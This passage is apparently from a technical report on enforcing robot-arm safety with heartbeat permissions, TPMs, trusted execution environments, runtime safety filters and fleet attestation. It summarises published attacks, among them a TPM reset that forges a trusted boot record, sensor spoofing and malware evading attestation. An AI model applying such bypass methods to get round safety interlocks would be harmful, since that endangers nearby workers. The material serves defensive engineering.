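The table assumes that the drive takes 10 milliseconds to react. Braking comes on top of these times.

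| Event | What removes the torque | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A worker enters the zone | The gate's countdown | 0.04 s |
| The trusted module crashes or its cable breaks | The gate's countdown | 0.04 s |
| The issuer signs a zero-second ticket | The TPM's pin | About 1 s after the ticket arrives |
| The TPM resets or loses power | The trusted module, after its next reading | About 1 s |
| The issuer stops signing, or the network fails | The TPM's pin | 4 to 5 minutes |
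| The pin's wire is broken when the ticket expires | The trusted module, after its next reading | About 1 s after expiry |

The delay of several minutes does not let the arm get closer to a worker, because the trusted module would check the zone 100 times a second. A hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1 centimetre between checks. The remote issuer decides whether the robot should be working at all, which rarely changes from one second to the next.

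If tickets are renewed every minute, a five-minute ticket keeps the robot running through any network outage of up to four minutes. A 90-second ticket would let the issuer stop the robot sooner, but it guarantees operation only through outages of up to 30 seconds. In either case, the trusted module can trigger a controlled stop a few seconds before the ticket expires.

Other programs that use the TPM can also cause unwanted stops, because a TPM normally handles one command at a time. Zhang (2026) reported that a change to the Linux kernel accidentally cut the time limit for creating a key from 300 seconds to 30. Several out of hundreds of test runs then failed on Intel machines with Infineon TPMs, which suggests that creating a key sometimes took more than 30 seconds. If the trusted module's request had to wait that long, the arm would stop unnecessarily. The robot should create keys only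 while its motors are off, or have a second TPM reserved for the timer.

### The wire between the processor and the TPM

A separate TPM chip exchanges messages with the processor over circuit-board wires that anyone who opens the robot can reach. The tickets need no further protection there, because an intruder can block them but not forge them.

The TPM's replies about the time left need protection, since a false reply could hide an expired countdown. The standard provides authenticated sessions for this. The two sides share a session key and exchange fresh nonces, and the TPM attaches a MAC to its reply so that the trusted module can detect if it was altered or replayed.

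Authenticated messages don't prevent someone from resetting the chip. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, tested a desktop board and a Lenovo laptop, each with a separate Infineon TPM. With physical access, they could reset the TPM while the computer kept running. This broke the basic assumption that the TPM resets only when the whole machine does.

The reset cleared the TPM's record of which software had started. The researchers replaced it with a false record that matched a trusted start-up, and the TPM released the key to the encrypted disk. The attack took about ten minutes. Eighteen years earlier, another researcher had demonstrated a similar reset on the previous generation of TPMs. Both tested machines used the same TPM model, but other models may share the weakness because it comes from having a separate chip that can reset on its own.

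On a robot, the reset could let the TPM attest to approved software while something else was running, so the issuer might keep signing tickets for a compromised machine. The reset would also silently clear the countdown and its policy. The two-speed design limits the danger from a cleared countdown because the authenticated session does not survive a reset. The trusted module gets no valid response to its next challenge and stops sending permissions. The module must then not open a new session until the whole robot has restarted, or the reset would cause only a brief pause.

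Werling and colleagues recommend TPMs built into the processor for new designs, because these have no external reset to attack. For computers with separate chips, they recommend also requiring a PIN, which a false start-up record cannot supply. An operator could enter a PIN when a robot starts work, but not at every renewal. They rate encrypting the wires as ineffective against this attack, because it protects the contents of commands but not the start-up log they used to build the false record.

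An integrated TPM may have no output pin of its own, in which case the expiry signal has to leave through one of the processor's pins. The designer then has to make sure that the main software cannot change that pin.

### The wire between the timer and the drive

The TPM's pin sends the drive only a voltage, with no nonce or MAC, so the drive cannot distinguish the timer's signal from one caused by a short circuit or tampered wiring. A stronger signature from the issuer would not change this.

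Industrial machines often use two wires for safe torque off and send brief test pulses along them to reveal short circuits. This works well against accidental faults but much less well against a person who wants to keep the motor running, because the pulses are not secret.

A better remedy is to check the permission inside the drive. The trusted module's fast permissions are already checked this way in the two-speed design, where a gate in the drive verifies each MAC. The cable to the gate carries only messages that an intruder cannot forge, and cutting it stops the arm. The only unprotected connection left is a few centimetres long and sealed in the same housing as the electronics that power the motor.

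The drive could also check the slow permission. It would generate its own nonce, verify the issuer's signature and run its own five-minute countdown, so resetting the TPM could no longer extend the drive's deadline. Signature checks are too slow for the fast heartbeat, but one a minute would take negligible time. The TPM's timer could return to its original purpose of restarting the computer. If tickets stopped arriving, the drive would stop the arm and the restart would remove the intruder's software.

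This arrangement requires the drive's maker to add key storage and signature checks to a certified safety device. Until such drives are available, a relay operated by the TPM's pin is easier to add to an existing robot, because many drives already have a safe torque off input. The relay, the TPM and the wire between them should then share a locked or sealed enclosure.

An arm with six joints usually has a drive for each joint. If each drive checks permissions separately, one drive's permission may lapse while the other five keep applying torque. The trusted module therefore has to monitor all six drives and stop the whole arm when any of them loses torque. A single gate for all six drives avoids the need for this monitoring, but it brings back an unprotected wire to each joint.

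### Sensors that erase the keys

A seal only slows down someone with tools and time, so a gate can also contain sensors that detect an attempt to open it. Common types include a switch under the lid, a fine wire mesh that breaks when drilled, and detectors for light, abnormal voltage or abnormal temperature. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed erasing a device's keys when such a sensor goes off.

Erasure works well with a heartbeat because it needs no separate stop signal. The gate needs its secret key to check the trusted module's permissions, so without the key it rejects every message and the arm loses torque within about 40 milliseconds. But the gate must treat a missing key as a fault. If erasure fills the key's memory with zeros and the gate keeps using those zeros as a key, anyone could compute valid permissions.

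The robot should also erase its attestation key, so a thief can't use it to obtain tickets for a different machine. The issuer's public key is not secret, but the sensors still have to prevent anyone from replacing it. A certificate for the TPM alone doesn't cover these protections. Infineon lists level 3 physical security under the US standard FIPS 140-2 as a target for its SLB 9673, but that rating would not extend to a relay or a drive elsewhere in the robot.

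False alarms are a serious problem because they destroy something that an operator cannot restore by pressing a button. A robot can also trigger them in many ways. Its motors heat the housing and pull down the supply voltage when they start, and a collision can shake a lid switch open.

Suppose a company has 200 robots, and each robot's sensors raise a false alarm once in ten years, causing 20 key erasures a year across the fleet. If a technician needs a day to visit each affected robot and install new keys, the company loses 480 hours of operation a year. If the same robots each made three unwanted network stops a year, and each stop took five minutes to clear, the company would lose only 50 hours.

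A two-stage response reduces this drawback. The first alarm stops the permissions, and an operator can inspect the robot and restart it. The gate erases its keys only if the alarm persists or a different kind of sensor confirms it. The delay gives an intruder a little more time, so it has to be shorter than the time needed to get from the lid to the key. Two sensors help less if the same event can trigger both, as a hard collision might.

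The sensors need a small battery because they have to work while the robot is switched off, which is when a thief is most likely to open it. When that battery runs down, the gate can either erase the keys or go unprotected. An early warning lets the owner replace the battery before either happens.

An attacker can set off the sensors on purpose to stop the robot, so erasing the keys makes most sense where a stopped robot is merely inconvenient. Repairs need an exception, such as a signed maintenance permission that suspends the sensors but keeps the torque off. Otherwise, every technician who opened the housing would have to install new keys before the robot could work again.

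## Checking the safety constraint inside a protected part of the processor

In the two-permission design, the arm's safety depends mostly on the trusted module, which checks the speed and the zone 100 times a second. The gate can verify that each permission is fresh and was made with the right key, but not that the zone was empty.

For the permission to show that the safety constraint holds, the trusted module has to read its sensors without relying on software that an intruder may control. The readings have to be recent, and the check has to run on time even if the rest of the processor is compromised. Researchers have built versions of these parts separately, mostly on small robots and cheap microcontrollers.

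### A rover whose motor commands pass through a check

The check can sit between a robot's control software and its motors. *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan and Mohan, 2019) presents Contego-TEE, a system that puts it there using TrustZone, the trusted execution environment (TEE) in many Arm processors. Hasan and Mohan tested it on a small rover with two motors and a Raspberry Pi 3 as its computer.

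When a program sends a command to a motor, extra code in the Linux kernel intercepts it and passes it to a checker on the trusted side. The checker looks up whether that program may use that motor. It then reads the robot's state and compares the command with what that state calls for.

The rover's job was to follow a line on the floor. A sensor reading *s* showed how far the rover had drifted to either side, and the manufacturer's threshold for correcting its course was 2,500. Hasan and Mohan translated the manufacturer's control code into three invariants, which are rules that every command must satisfy:

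- If *s* is below −2,500, turn right at a set speed.
- If *s* is above 2,500, turn left at the same speed.
- Otherwise, drive forward at a second set speed.

Another rule limits how many commands a program may send in each control period.

When a command violates the safety constraint, Contego-TEE can ignore it, so the motors continue with the last valid command, or replace it with a safe one. The rover used both responses. In one test, malicious code in the control program switched off a motor. The unprotected rover stalled, but with the checker running it received the correct commands and kept following the line. In the other test, the malicious code sent a burst of requests to go faster. The unprotected rover sped up, while the protected one ignored the extra requests and held a steady speed.

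Over 10,000 trials, the checks added an average of about 20 milliseconds to each run of the control program, and 34 to 43 milliseconds in the worst case. Hasan and Mohan conclude that this setup suits controllers that run 15 times a second or slower. The arm's trusted module has only 10 milliseconds per check, so it would need faster switching or a processor of its own.

A robot that works near people would also need a different response, because if its last valid command was to drive forward, ignoring later commands would keep it moving. A heartbeat system would instead withhold the next permission, so the motors would stop.

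The interception code runs in the Linux kernel, so an intruder who took over the kernel might bypass the checker, unless the hardware reserved the motor connection for the trusted side. The arm's gate avoids this problem because the motor gets no torque without a permission that only the trusted module can make.

The invariants also depend on the rover's task being simple. The rover has one correct command in any state, so the checker can compute that command independently. An arm that moves freely has many acceptable commands, so a checker can only set limits on them.

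### Checking only some of the commands

Each switch to the trusted side takes time, and a robot may send several commands in quick succession. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, measured about 66 milliseconds per switch on a Raspberry Pi. Their rover's control program sent four commands every 200 milliseconds. When all four were checked, the program took 261 milliseconds and missed its deadline.

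Their system, SCATE, checks a random selection that changes each time. A fixed selection would be easy to defeat, because an intruder could falsify only the commands that nobody checks. To choose the probabilities, Hasan and Mohan model a game between the designer and an attacker who knows the designer's strategy. The designer gives each command a weight for its importance. If the designer checks a set of commands *A*, the attacker falsifies a different set *B*, and the two overlap, then

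designer's reward = *W*(*A*) / *W*(*A* ∪ *B*) and designer's cost = *W*(*B*) / *W*(*A* ∪ *B*),

where *W* adds up the weights in a set and *A* ∪ *B* contains every command in either set. An exact match earns a large reward, and a complete miss carries a large cost. An optimisation program then finds the probabilities that serve the designer best against the attacker's best reply.

In one example, a rover sends three commands and has time to check two. It checks the first and second together 25 percent of the time, the second and third 25 percent, and the first and third 50 percent. The first and third commands therefore each have a 75 percent chance of being checked, and the second has a 50 percent chance.

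They attacked four machines 1,000 times each. The attack on a four-propeller drone's flight controller corrupted control settings and sent a wrong signal to one motor. A false joint angle kept the robot arm from returning to its starting position. The table shows how many control periods passed before SCATE detected the attack.

| | Rover | Flight controller | Robot arm | Syringe pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
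| Commands checked | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Control period | 200 ms | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms |
| Average delay | 1 period | 2 periods | 3 periods | 2 periods |
| 99th-percentile delay | 3 periods | 8 periods | 12 periods | 8 periods |
| The same in seconds | 0.6 s | 1.6 s | 3 s | 2.4 s |

SCATE met the deadlines on all four machines, while checking every command missed them. SCATE also used 30 to 47 percent less processor time than checking every command.

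The delays fit a model in which a false command has a probability *p* of being checked in each period, so it escapes *n* periods in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the arm, *p* = 1/3 gives an average delay of three periods and a 99th percentile of 12, which matches the measurements. SCATE therefore seems to have checked the false command only a third of the time, although it checked half of the arm's commands overall.

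False commands reach the motor until SCATE happens to select one for checking. Hasan and Mohan argue that inertia gives the system time, since a drone whose propellers stop does not lose all its height at once. That argument is weaker for a robot arm beside a worker, because even at 250 mm per second the arm moves 0.75 m in three seconds. Hasan and Mohan also assume that the checker always recognises a false command when it examines one.

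They suggest sending several commands to the trusted side together, so that the program switches only once. Simpler software would also shorten each switch, which took only 2 milliseconds on a simulated Arm microcontroller without Linux.

A heartbeat mostly avoids the need to choose which commands to check, because the trusted module measures the arm's actual speed once per permission, however many commands produced that speed. But the module can detect a bad command only after the arm has started to respond, so the stop has to be fast.

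### Making sure that the check runs

An intruder who cannot alter a check may still be able to keep it from running. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) prevents this on the cheapest microcontrollers, which have no trusted execution environment, by adding a small circuit that monitors the processor's internal signals. When a chosen event occurs, the processor must run a trusted routine from beginning to end. The main software cannot change the routine, interrupt it or disable the event that starts it. Any attempt resets the chip, and the trusted routine is the first program to run afterwards.

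In one GAROTA example, a rising temperature changes the voltage on a pin and the routine sounds an alarm, even if malware controls all the other software. In another, a timer starts the routine at regular intervals. A trusted module could check speed and distance this way. A network message can also start the routine. CIDER and Lazarus respond only to a timer, but they run on existing chips, whereas GAROTA needs a modified one.

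GAROTA adds 42 look-up tables (basic blocks of logic) and 33 registers to the MSP430, a common low-power microcontroller, increases of 2.3 and 4.8 percent. It reserves 2 kilobytes of program memory by default and did not noticeably slow the software. Aliaj and colleagues formally proved that the circuit meets its specification, but whoever writes the routine must ensure that it is correct. The main software regains control of the processor when the routine ends, so the arm still needs its operator-reset latch to keep torque off.

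*ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) combines a routine that is guaranteed to run with remote approval. Its circuit logs every jump a program makes, so a remote verifier can reconstruct the program's path through its code. When a timer expires, the log fills up, or the program ends or restarts, the trusted routine sends the log to the verifier with a message authentication code (MAC) and waits for a reply. The verifier either lets the program continue or orders a repair, such as an update or a shutdown. Unlike CIDER's issuer, which can check only which program started, ACFA's verifier can also check whether an intruder later diverted it.

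ACFA adds 275 look-up tables and 202 registers, an increase of about 18.7 percent over the unmodified processor, and uses 1.6 percent more power. For a robot, the pauses for reporting may matter more than this overhead. With half a kilobyte of memory for the log, a syringe pump program had to send nine reports in one run and pause after each. ACFA would therefore suit the arm's slow permission better than its fast one.

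In the strict version of ACFA, anyone who jams the network halts the device. Caulfield and colleagues also describe a version that resumes after a time limit, but that could let a hijacked program keep running while the verifier's replies are blocked.

The log can also miss attacks that change only data. If an intruder raised a stored speed limit from 0.25 to 2.5 metres per second, the program would still follow a legitimate path, and the log would look normal. Caulfield and colleagues suggest logging the program's inputs too, so the verifier can replay the whole run.

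### The gap between checking and acting

Even when a check runs on time, its result applies only to the moment it ran. Malware can evade attestation by changing a device's program, carrying out its attack and restoring the original before the next measurement. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, analyse this gap, called "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU).

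Measuring more often is an expensive remedy. On a typical cheap microcontroller, measuring 4 kilobytes of program takes 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. Suppose the fastest malware needs one million cycles to arrive, act and leave. The pauses between measurements then have to be shorter than that, which leaves the device's real work less than

10⁶ / (10⁶ + 3.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 21.7 percent

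of the processor's time.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues instead add a circuit that records when the program memory last changed. Software cannot alter this record, and the attestation includes it, so a single measurement can show that the program has not changed since the recorded time. For devices without a reliable clock, a second version records one of the verifier's challenges instead of the time. Both versions can detect a change only after it happens and cannot prevent it.

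The arm has the same gap between checking the zone and moving, but no circuit can record every change in a room. A worker may step forward just after a scan. The trusted module therefore has to keep enough distance for the worst that could happen before its next decision takes effect.

### A speed limit near people

Suppose the safety constraint limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within 1 metre. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) uses a similar rule for a humanoid robot, which may move at up to 30 percent of its top speed when a person is within 1 metre and must stop when the person is within 0.5 metres.

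The comparison takes a few instructions, but it relies on several other parts:

| Part | What it provides | How it could make an unsafe state look safe |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sensors | The arm's speed | They report too low a speed |
| Laser scanner | The distance to the nearest person | It repeats an old distance or misses someone behind a crate |
| Clock | The age of each reading | It runs slow, so old readings seem recent |
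| Stored settings | The limits and the arm's dimensions | Someone raises a limit or enters the wrong tool length |
| Program | The comparison | It has a bug or runs late |

The module's settings are easy to overlook. If a joint turns at 0.25 radians per second and the tool's tip is 1 metre away, the tip moves at 0.25 metres per second. If a worker then fits a tool that is 0.2 metres longer, the tip moves at 0.30 metres per second, but the module still calculates 0.25 if the length setting isn't updated.

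The module also has to act before the person reaches the 1-metre boundary. Let *v* be the arm's speed, *u* the person's walking speed, *t* the delay between the reading and the start of braking, *a* the arm's deceleration and *e* the scanner's largest error. If the arm and the person move straight towards each other, the arm has to start its response when the person is

*D* = 1 + (*v* + *u*)*t* + (*v*² − 0.25²)/(2*a*) + *u*(*v* − 0.25)/*a* + *e*

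metres away. The second term covers the delay, and the next two cover the distances that the arm and the person travel while the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second. With *v* = 1 m/s, *u* = 1.6 m/s, *t* = 0.1 s, *a* = 5 m/s² and *e* = 0.05 m, *D* is about 1.64 metres. If the module waited for a reading of 1 metre, the person could be only about 0.4 metres away before the arm had slowed enough. Each further 0.1 seconds of delay adds 0.26 metres to *D*.

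### False and stale readings

Suppose the scanner freezes while the nearest person is 3 metres away and keeps reporting that distance as the person walks up to the arm. The trusted module reads 3 metres, finds the speed acceptable and makes a permission with the right key and the current number. The gate receives it on time and every check succeeds, so the arm keeps moving at full speed beside the person. The number shows that the permission is new but doesn't indicate the age of the reading.

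The freshness check therefore has to start at the sensor. The module can send the scanner a nonce and require a reply that contains the nonce, the measurement and a MAC. This stops an intruder on the cable from altering or replaying measurements. The scanner must also take a new measurement for each reply, because a faulty scanner could attach a fresh nonce to an old measurement.

Authentication cannot help if the scanner's readings are false, for instance because a laser is imitating reflections. False satellite signals can also give a robot the wrong location. Feng and colleagues warn that such deception can cause unsafe movement without triggering checks on an instruction's meaning, because the instruction may be harmless.

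A second sensor of a different type, such as radar, makes deception harder. If each sensor misses a person once in 1,000 checks and the misses are independent, both miss the person once in a million checks. But if either sensor can stop the arm, the number of false alarms roughly doubles. The misses are also not independent if an obstacle such as a crate blocks both sensors' view.

Bajrami and colleagues' humanoid measures its distance to people with a depth camera. Because the camera has no safety rating, they require the robot to stop whenever the camera disconnects. This rule doesn't detect a connected camera that reports the wrong distance.

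How much a bad reading matters also depends on how the checker uses it. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) reports simulations that gave the safety software noisy distances or late information about obstacles without changing the scene. One method, PFM, had many more collisions with even modest noise, but the fewest when information arrived late. Another, SSA, coped better with noise but had the most collisions at long delays, so a designer who tested only for noise could choose the method that handles long delays worst.

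Mathematical guarantees don't remove this dependence. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) presents a method for keeping robots within safe limits, but its guarantee holds only if the map of the surroundings is valid, and the method doesn't certify the map itself.

### Robots driven by learned models

Runtime checks matter more as robots take their movements from learned models, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. According to *VLPSA* (2026), these models produce actions in batches, at a slower rate than the robot's controller needs. *VLPSA* therefore checks each action separately just before the robot carries it out, and its checks cover the whole arm and any object it holds. The filter in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) bases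 its decisions on the geometry of the work area. Both methods work outside the learned model and don't require retraining it.

Many such filters use a control barrier function, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as fast to compute and minimally invasive. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive in safe states and requires that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

so *h* can shrink only slowly as it nears zero. The filter changes a command just enough to satisfy this condition. For a person standing still at distance *d*, the designer could choose *h* = *d* − 0.75 metres and *α* = 1 per second. The arm could then approach at 1 metre per second from 1.75 metres away, but only at 0.25 metres per second from 1 metre. A trusted module could calculate the same limit and withhold its permission if the measured speed exceeded it.

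Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter of this type on a Unitree G1 humanoid. They set the filter to keep the robot's tool at least 5 cm from one of two neighbouring switches while an operator with a virtual-reality headset guided the arm to the other. The robot operated the chosen switch in 10 of 12 attempts and never operated the wrong one. In a separate simulation, all nine attempts with the filter were safe, compared with five of nine without it.

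The filter builds its model of the scene once, from the robot's head camera, before the arm starts to move. This works for switches fixed to a wall, but the model would not include a person who walked up later. Liu and colleagues designed the filter to correct an operator's imprecise commands, so using it against an intruder would also require protecting the filter, the camera and the path to the motors.

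Some filters are learned and work from a compressed version of the camera image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that such a filter can react to an obstacle only if the compression preserves it, because the obstacle appears only in the image, while the robot's own sensors measure its speed. In two of the three compressed versions tested, nearly every safe movement was indistinguishable from some dangerous one. The third was designed for safety, and its filter blocked about half as many safe movements. The speed in the arm's rule is therefore much easier to verify than the distance.

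### Which constraints a module can check

Bajrami and colleagues call a constraint "hard" if a machine can determine from measurements both when it applies and whether the robot has obeyed it. Their other examples, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, depend on context.

| Constraint | What the module needs | Can a small trusted module check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint speed stays below a limit | A joint sensor and a clock | Yes |
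| The robot stays inside its work area | A position sensor and stored boundaries | Yes, within the sensor's error |
| The arm slows when a person is near | A sensor that reliably detects people | The comparison is easy, but detection is harder |
| The robot never offers a blade first | Recognition of the tool, its direction and the person | Not from a simple measurement |
| The robot pauses if the operator seems distracted | A judgement about the person's attention | Not from a simple measurement |

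*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that keeping a person safe may depend on distance, force, temperature and what the robot is carrying. Stopping may also do harm, for instance if sudden braking spills a hot drink. The trusted module therefore has to check both that the current movement is acceptable and that the robot can still stop safely.

Language models can judge some of these situations, but they are a poor replacement for the numerical checks. Bajrami and colleagues gave four small models written safety rules and simulated sensor readings, then ran 40 sessions of 100 commands each. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. Shortening the conversation history reduced other mistakes but raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session.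 These models are well behind the best of 2026, but a fixed program can enforce the same numerical limits every time.

Speed is another obstacle. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a system that described camera images and asked a language model about hazards took 6 to 51 seconds to respond, with an average of 20 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 5 metres in 20 seconds. Faster models and computers would shorten the delay, but the system would have to respond about 2,000 times faster to keep up with a check every 10 milliseconds.

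A robot could still use a language model's judgement if the model could tighten the limits but not loosen them. If the model detected that an operator was distracted, it could request that the trusted module lower the maximum speed from 0.25 to 0.1 metres per second, and only an operator could raise it again. A false alarm would delay the robot, and if the model missed a hazard, the module would still enforce the original limit.

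## Fleets in which a device that misses one heartbeat is shut out

A trusted module can reliably confirm a robot's speed and surroundings only as long as nobody has opened the module and copied its keys. Tamper sensors can detect an opening, but cheap devices rarely have them. Getting secrets out of a chip usually requires switching the device off for a while, so the other devices in a fleet can treat missed heartbeats as a possible sign of tampering.

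*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) presents a scheme based on this idea for networks whose devices relay messages for one another. All the devices share a secret that changes at set intervals, and a device needs the current secret to receive the next. A device that is offline for a whole interval misses a secret and can't obtain any later one. The scheme doesn't stop motors, but it could prevent a robot from rejoining its fleet after someone has taken it apart.

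### Three periods with four devices

The scheme divides time into periods of equal length. At the start of period *t*, one device, the leader, draws a random secret *S*ₜ₊₁ for the next period. Each pair of neighbours *i* and *j* also has a permanent key *k*ᵢⱼ that no other device holds. The pair encrypts its messages with

*K* = *S*ₜ ⊕ *k*ᵢⱼ,

where ⊕ combines the two numbers bit by bit. The new secret spreads from neighbour to neighbour:

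1. A device that has *S*ₜ₊₁ announces this to its neighbours.
2. A neighbour replies with a fixed text encrypted with *K*.
3. If the text decrypts correctly, the neighbour must hold both *S*ₜ and *k*ᵢⱼ, so the device sends it *S*ₜ₊₁, also encrypted with *K*.
4. The neighbour stores the new secret and announces it in turn.

Suppose a fleet has a leader, A, and three other devices, B, C and D. Someone switches D off at the end of period 1 and back on at the start of period 3. The table shows the current and next secrets each device holds once the new secret has spread.

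| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | *S*₁, *S*₂ | *S*₁, *S*₂ | *S*₁, *S*₂ | *S*₁, *S*₂ |
| Period 2 | *S*₂, *S*₃ | *S*₂, *S*₃ | *S*₂, *S*₃ | *S*₁, *S*₂ (offline) |
| Period 3 | *S*₃, *S*₄ | *S*₃, *S*₄ | *S*₃, *S*₄ | *S*₁, *S*₂ (shut out) |

In period 3, D's neighbours accept only replies encrypted with *S*₃, so D never receives *S*₄. D can't calculate *S*₃ from the older secrets, because each secret is an independent random number. A recording of the radio traffic from period 2 doesn't help either, because when B sent *S*₃ to C, it encrypted the message with *S*₂ and the key that only B and C share.

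The operator's attestation requests use the same encryption, so D can't answer them, and the operator's report lists only A, B and C as healthy. This list is reliable as long as an intruder has captured fewer than half of the devices. A simpler report, which states only whether the whole fleet is healthy, is reliable as long as the intruder hasn't captured every device.

### How the attack time limits the period

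The scheme assumes that opening a device takes it offline for at least a known time *t*_attack. The period may then last at most half that time.

For example, suppose each period lasts five minutes. An intruder switches D off early in period 1, just after D has received *S*₂. That secret remains valid until the end of period 2, so the intruder has almost ten minutes to open D, copy its secrets and use *S*₂ to request *S*₃. Only an absence of at least ten minutes is certain to cover a whole period.

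The same calculation applies to an accidental loss of contact. An outage shorter than one period never excludes a device that has neighbours in range before and after the outage. If the outage lasts between one and two periods, the outcome depends on when it starts. With five-minute periods, an outage of seven and a half minutes has a 50 percent chance of excluding the device.

If an intruder can open a device in eight minutes, five-minute periods aren't safe. The intruder could keep obtaining each new secret and pass it to devices captured earlier. Those devices still have the keys they share with their neighbours and lack only the current secret, so a single fast attack could undo every previous exclusion.

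Ordinary attacks of this kind are much slower. Kohnhäuser (2019) writes in *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems* that attacks that open a chip's packaging take hours to weeks in a specialised laboratory. A fleet whose chips resist such attacks for at least two hours could use one-hour heartbeat periods.

Attacks that leave the device running are a more serious gap. An intruder might work out a key by measuring a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, without the device ever missing a secret. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA*, estimate that such attacks take from a few minutes to a day, and argue that people would probably notice the bulky instruments. People are less likely to notice them around a robot parked in an empty building overnight. The reset attack on TPMs described earlier also left the computer running. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues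 (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 schemes for fleets and found that few consider attacks on a running device. Protection against these attacks has to come from the chip, for instance from shielding.

A robot is also vulnerable because it contains several computers, so someone could replace a motor drive while the radio and its secret stayed online. The trusted module should therefore hold the secret, and should stop taking part in the exchange if it loses contact with the gate in the drive.

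### DARPA and the cost of hearing from everyone

DARPA, the earlier scheme by Ibrahim and colleagues, also detects captured devices by their absence, but it doesn't use a changing shared secret. Every device regularly sends a signed heartbeat to every other device and logs the ones it receives. The operator later collects the logs and checks for missing heartbeats. A version that uses fewer resources replaces the signatures with message authentication codes (MACs) and reports only whether any device was ever absent.

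| | DARPA | Changing secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each device must receive | A heartbeat from every other device | One new secret |
| Messages among *n* devices | Grow with *n*² | Grow with *n* |
| Simulated time for one round | About 13 s for 1,000 devices | Under 2.3 s for 500,000 devices |
| Energy | Estimate grows with *n*² using signatures, with *n* using MACs | No estimate, but about 104 bytes per device per period |
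| After an absence | The operator finds out at the next check | The other devices shut the device out |

Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer calculate that their scheme is 27 times faster than DARPA with 2,000 devices. They assumed somewhat faster radio links, but these account for less than a factor of two of the difference. Their figure of 3,800 times faster with 500,000 devices is weaker evidence because it extrapolates DARPA's results. Both teams simulated whole networks, using timings measured on small processors.

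The fast times also assume that the devices stay still and form a tree, in which even 500,000 devices are at most seven steps from the leader. Kohnhäuser's simulation is a better guide to robots because its devices moved at random through a square kilometre at 5 to 15 metres per second, with a radio range of 50 metres and five-minute periods. The improved 2019 version of the scheme ran for an average of 2.5 days with 35 devices, and 72.8 days with 55, before it excluded a healthy device.

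Most false exclusions happened because a device met no other device for a whole period. Longer periods or more devices would prevent this, but faster processors or radios wouldn't. At the same rates, the smaller fleet would have about 146 false exclusions a year and the larger one about five. An operator might accept five inspections a year, but probably not 146.

DARPA also exposed a weakness that affects later schemes. Malware that turns back a device's clock might make that device accept a late heartbeat from a captured device as on time. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore require a clock that software can read but not change, and so does the changing-secret scheme.

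### When the leader fails

If the leader breaks down, nobody receives a new secret, and without a remedy every device would be shut out. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer therefore reserve the last part of each period for electing a new leader. Any device still without a new secret generates its own and announces it with its identity number. Devices adopt the secret sent with the lowest identity number they hear, and the device with that number becomes the leader. In a simulation of 60 moving devices, 150 seconds was enough on average for all of them to agree.

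An election can't help devices that are out of contact with each other. If a fleet splits into two groups for a whole period, each group elects its own leader, and the two groups then have different secrets and can't reunite. Jamming that lasts a whole period is worse, because it leaves every device with its own secret. An ordinary heartbeat could resume when the jamming stopped, but here someone would have to readmit the robots by hand. The designers leave jamming out of scope because it can't make a captured device look healthy.

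The 2019 version lets several leaders' secrets be valid at once. A device needs to share only one of them with a neighbour, and the fleet stays intact as long as such links connect all its members. Without this change, a fleet needed about 60 percent more devices in the same area to run just as long without wrongly excluding one.

PASTA, also in Kohnhäuser's thesis, needs no leader. The devices in contact regularly sign a joint, dated statement that they are present and healthy, and any of them can start a signing. A device becomes suspect only when the latest statement that includes it is older than *t*_attack. In the earlier example, a device can therefore be absent for almost ten minutes, whereas the changing secret guarantees it only five minutes. In simulation, more than a million devices arranged in a tree produced a statement in under a second, but 10,000 in a single chain took 192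 seconds.

PASTA can also reunite groups if an intruder can attack only a limited number of devices at once. Suppose each attack takes ten minutes and the limit is two devices. If five robots were healthy 29 minutes ago, the intruder has had time to capture at most four, so at least one is still healthy. Healthy robots sign only with other healthy robots, so a new statement signed by all five shows that all five are healthy. The argument fails if the intruder has more equipment than the operator assumed, and it never works for a robot that was alone.

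Other designers have changed different parts of the scheme. *slimIoT* (2018) combines frequent attestation with changing secrets and drops the requirement that at least half the devices be healthy. HolA (2022), which Ahmadi and colleagues describe, starts heartbeats only after a device has failed to answer an attestation request, which avoids most of the routine traffic. *ESAU* (2026) uses a cloud service to verify the fleet without having to trust that service.

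### Radio gaps, flat batteries and repairs

A warehouse with a server and reliable Wi-Fi gains little from a changing secret. If every robot requests a ticket once a minute, the issuer can refuse any robot that has been silent for too long. The scheme is more useful where robots can often communicate only with each other, such as in a mine. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer suggest delivery drones as a future application.

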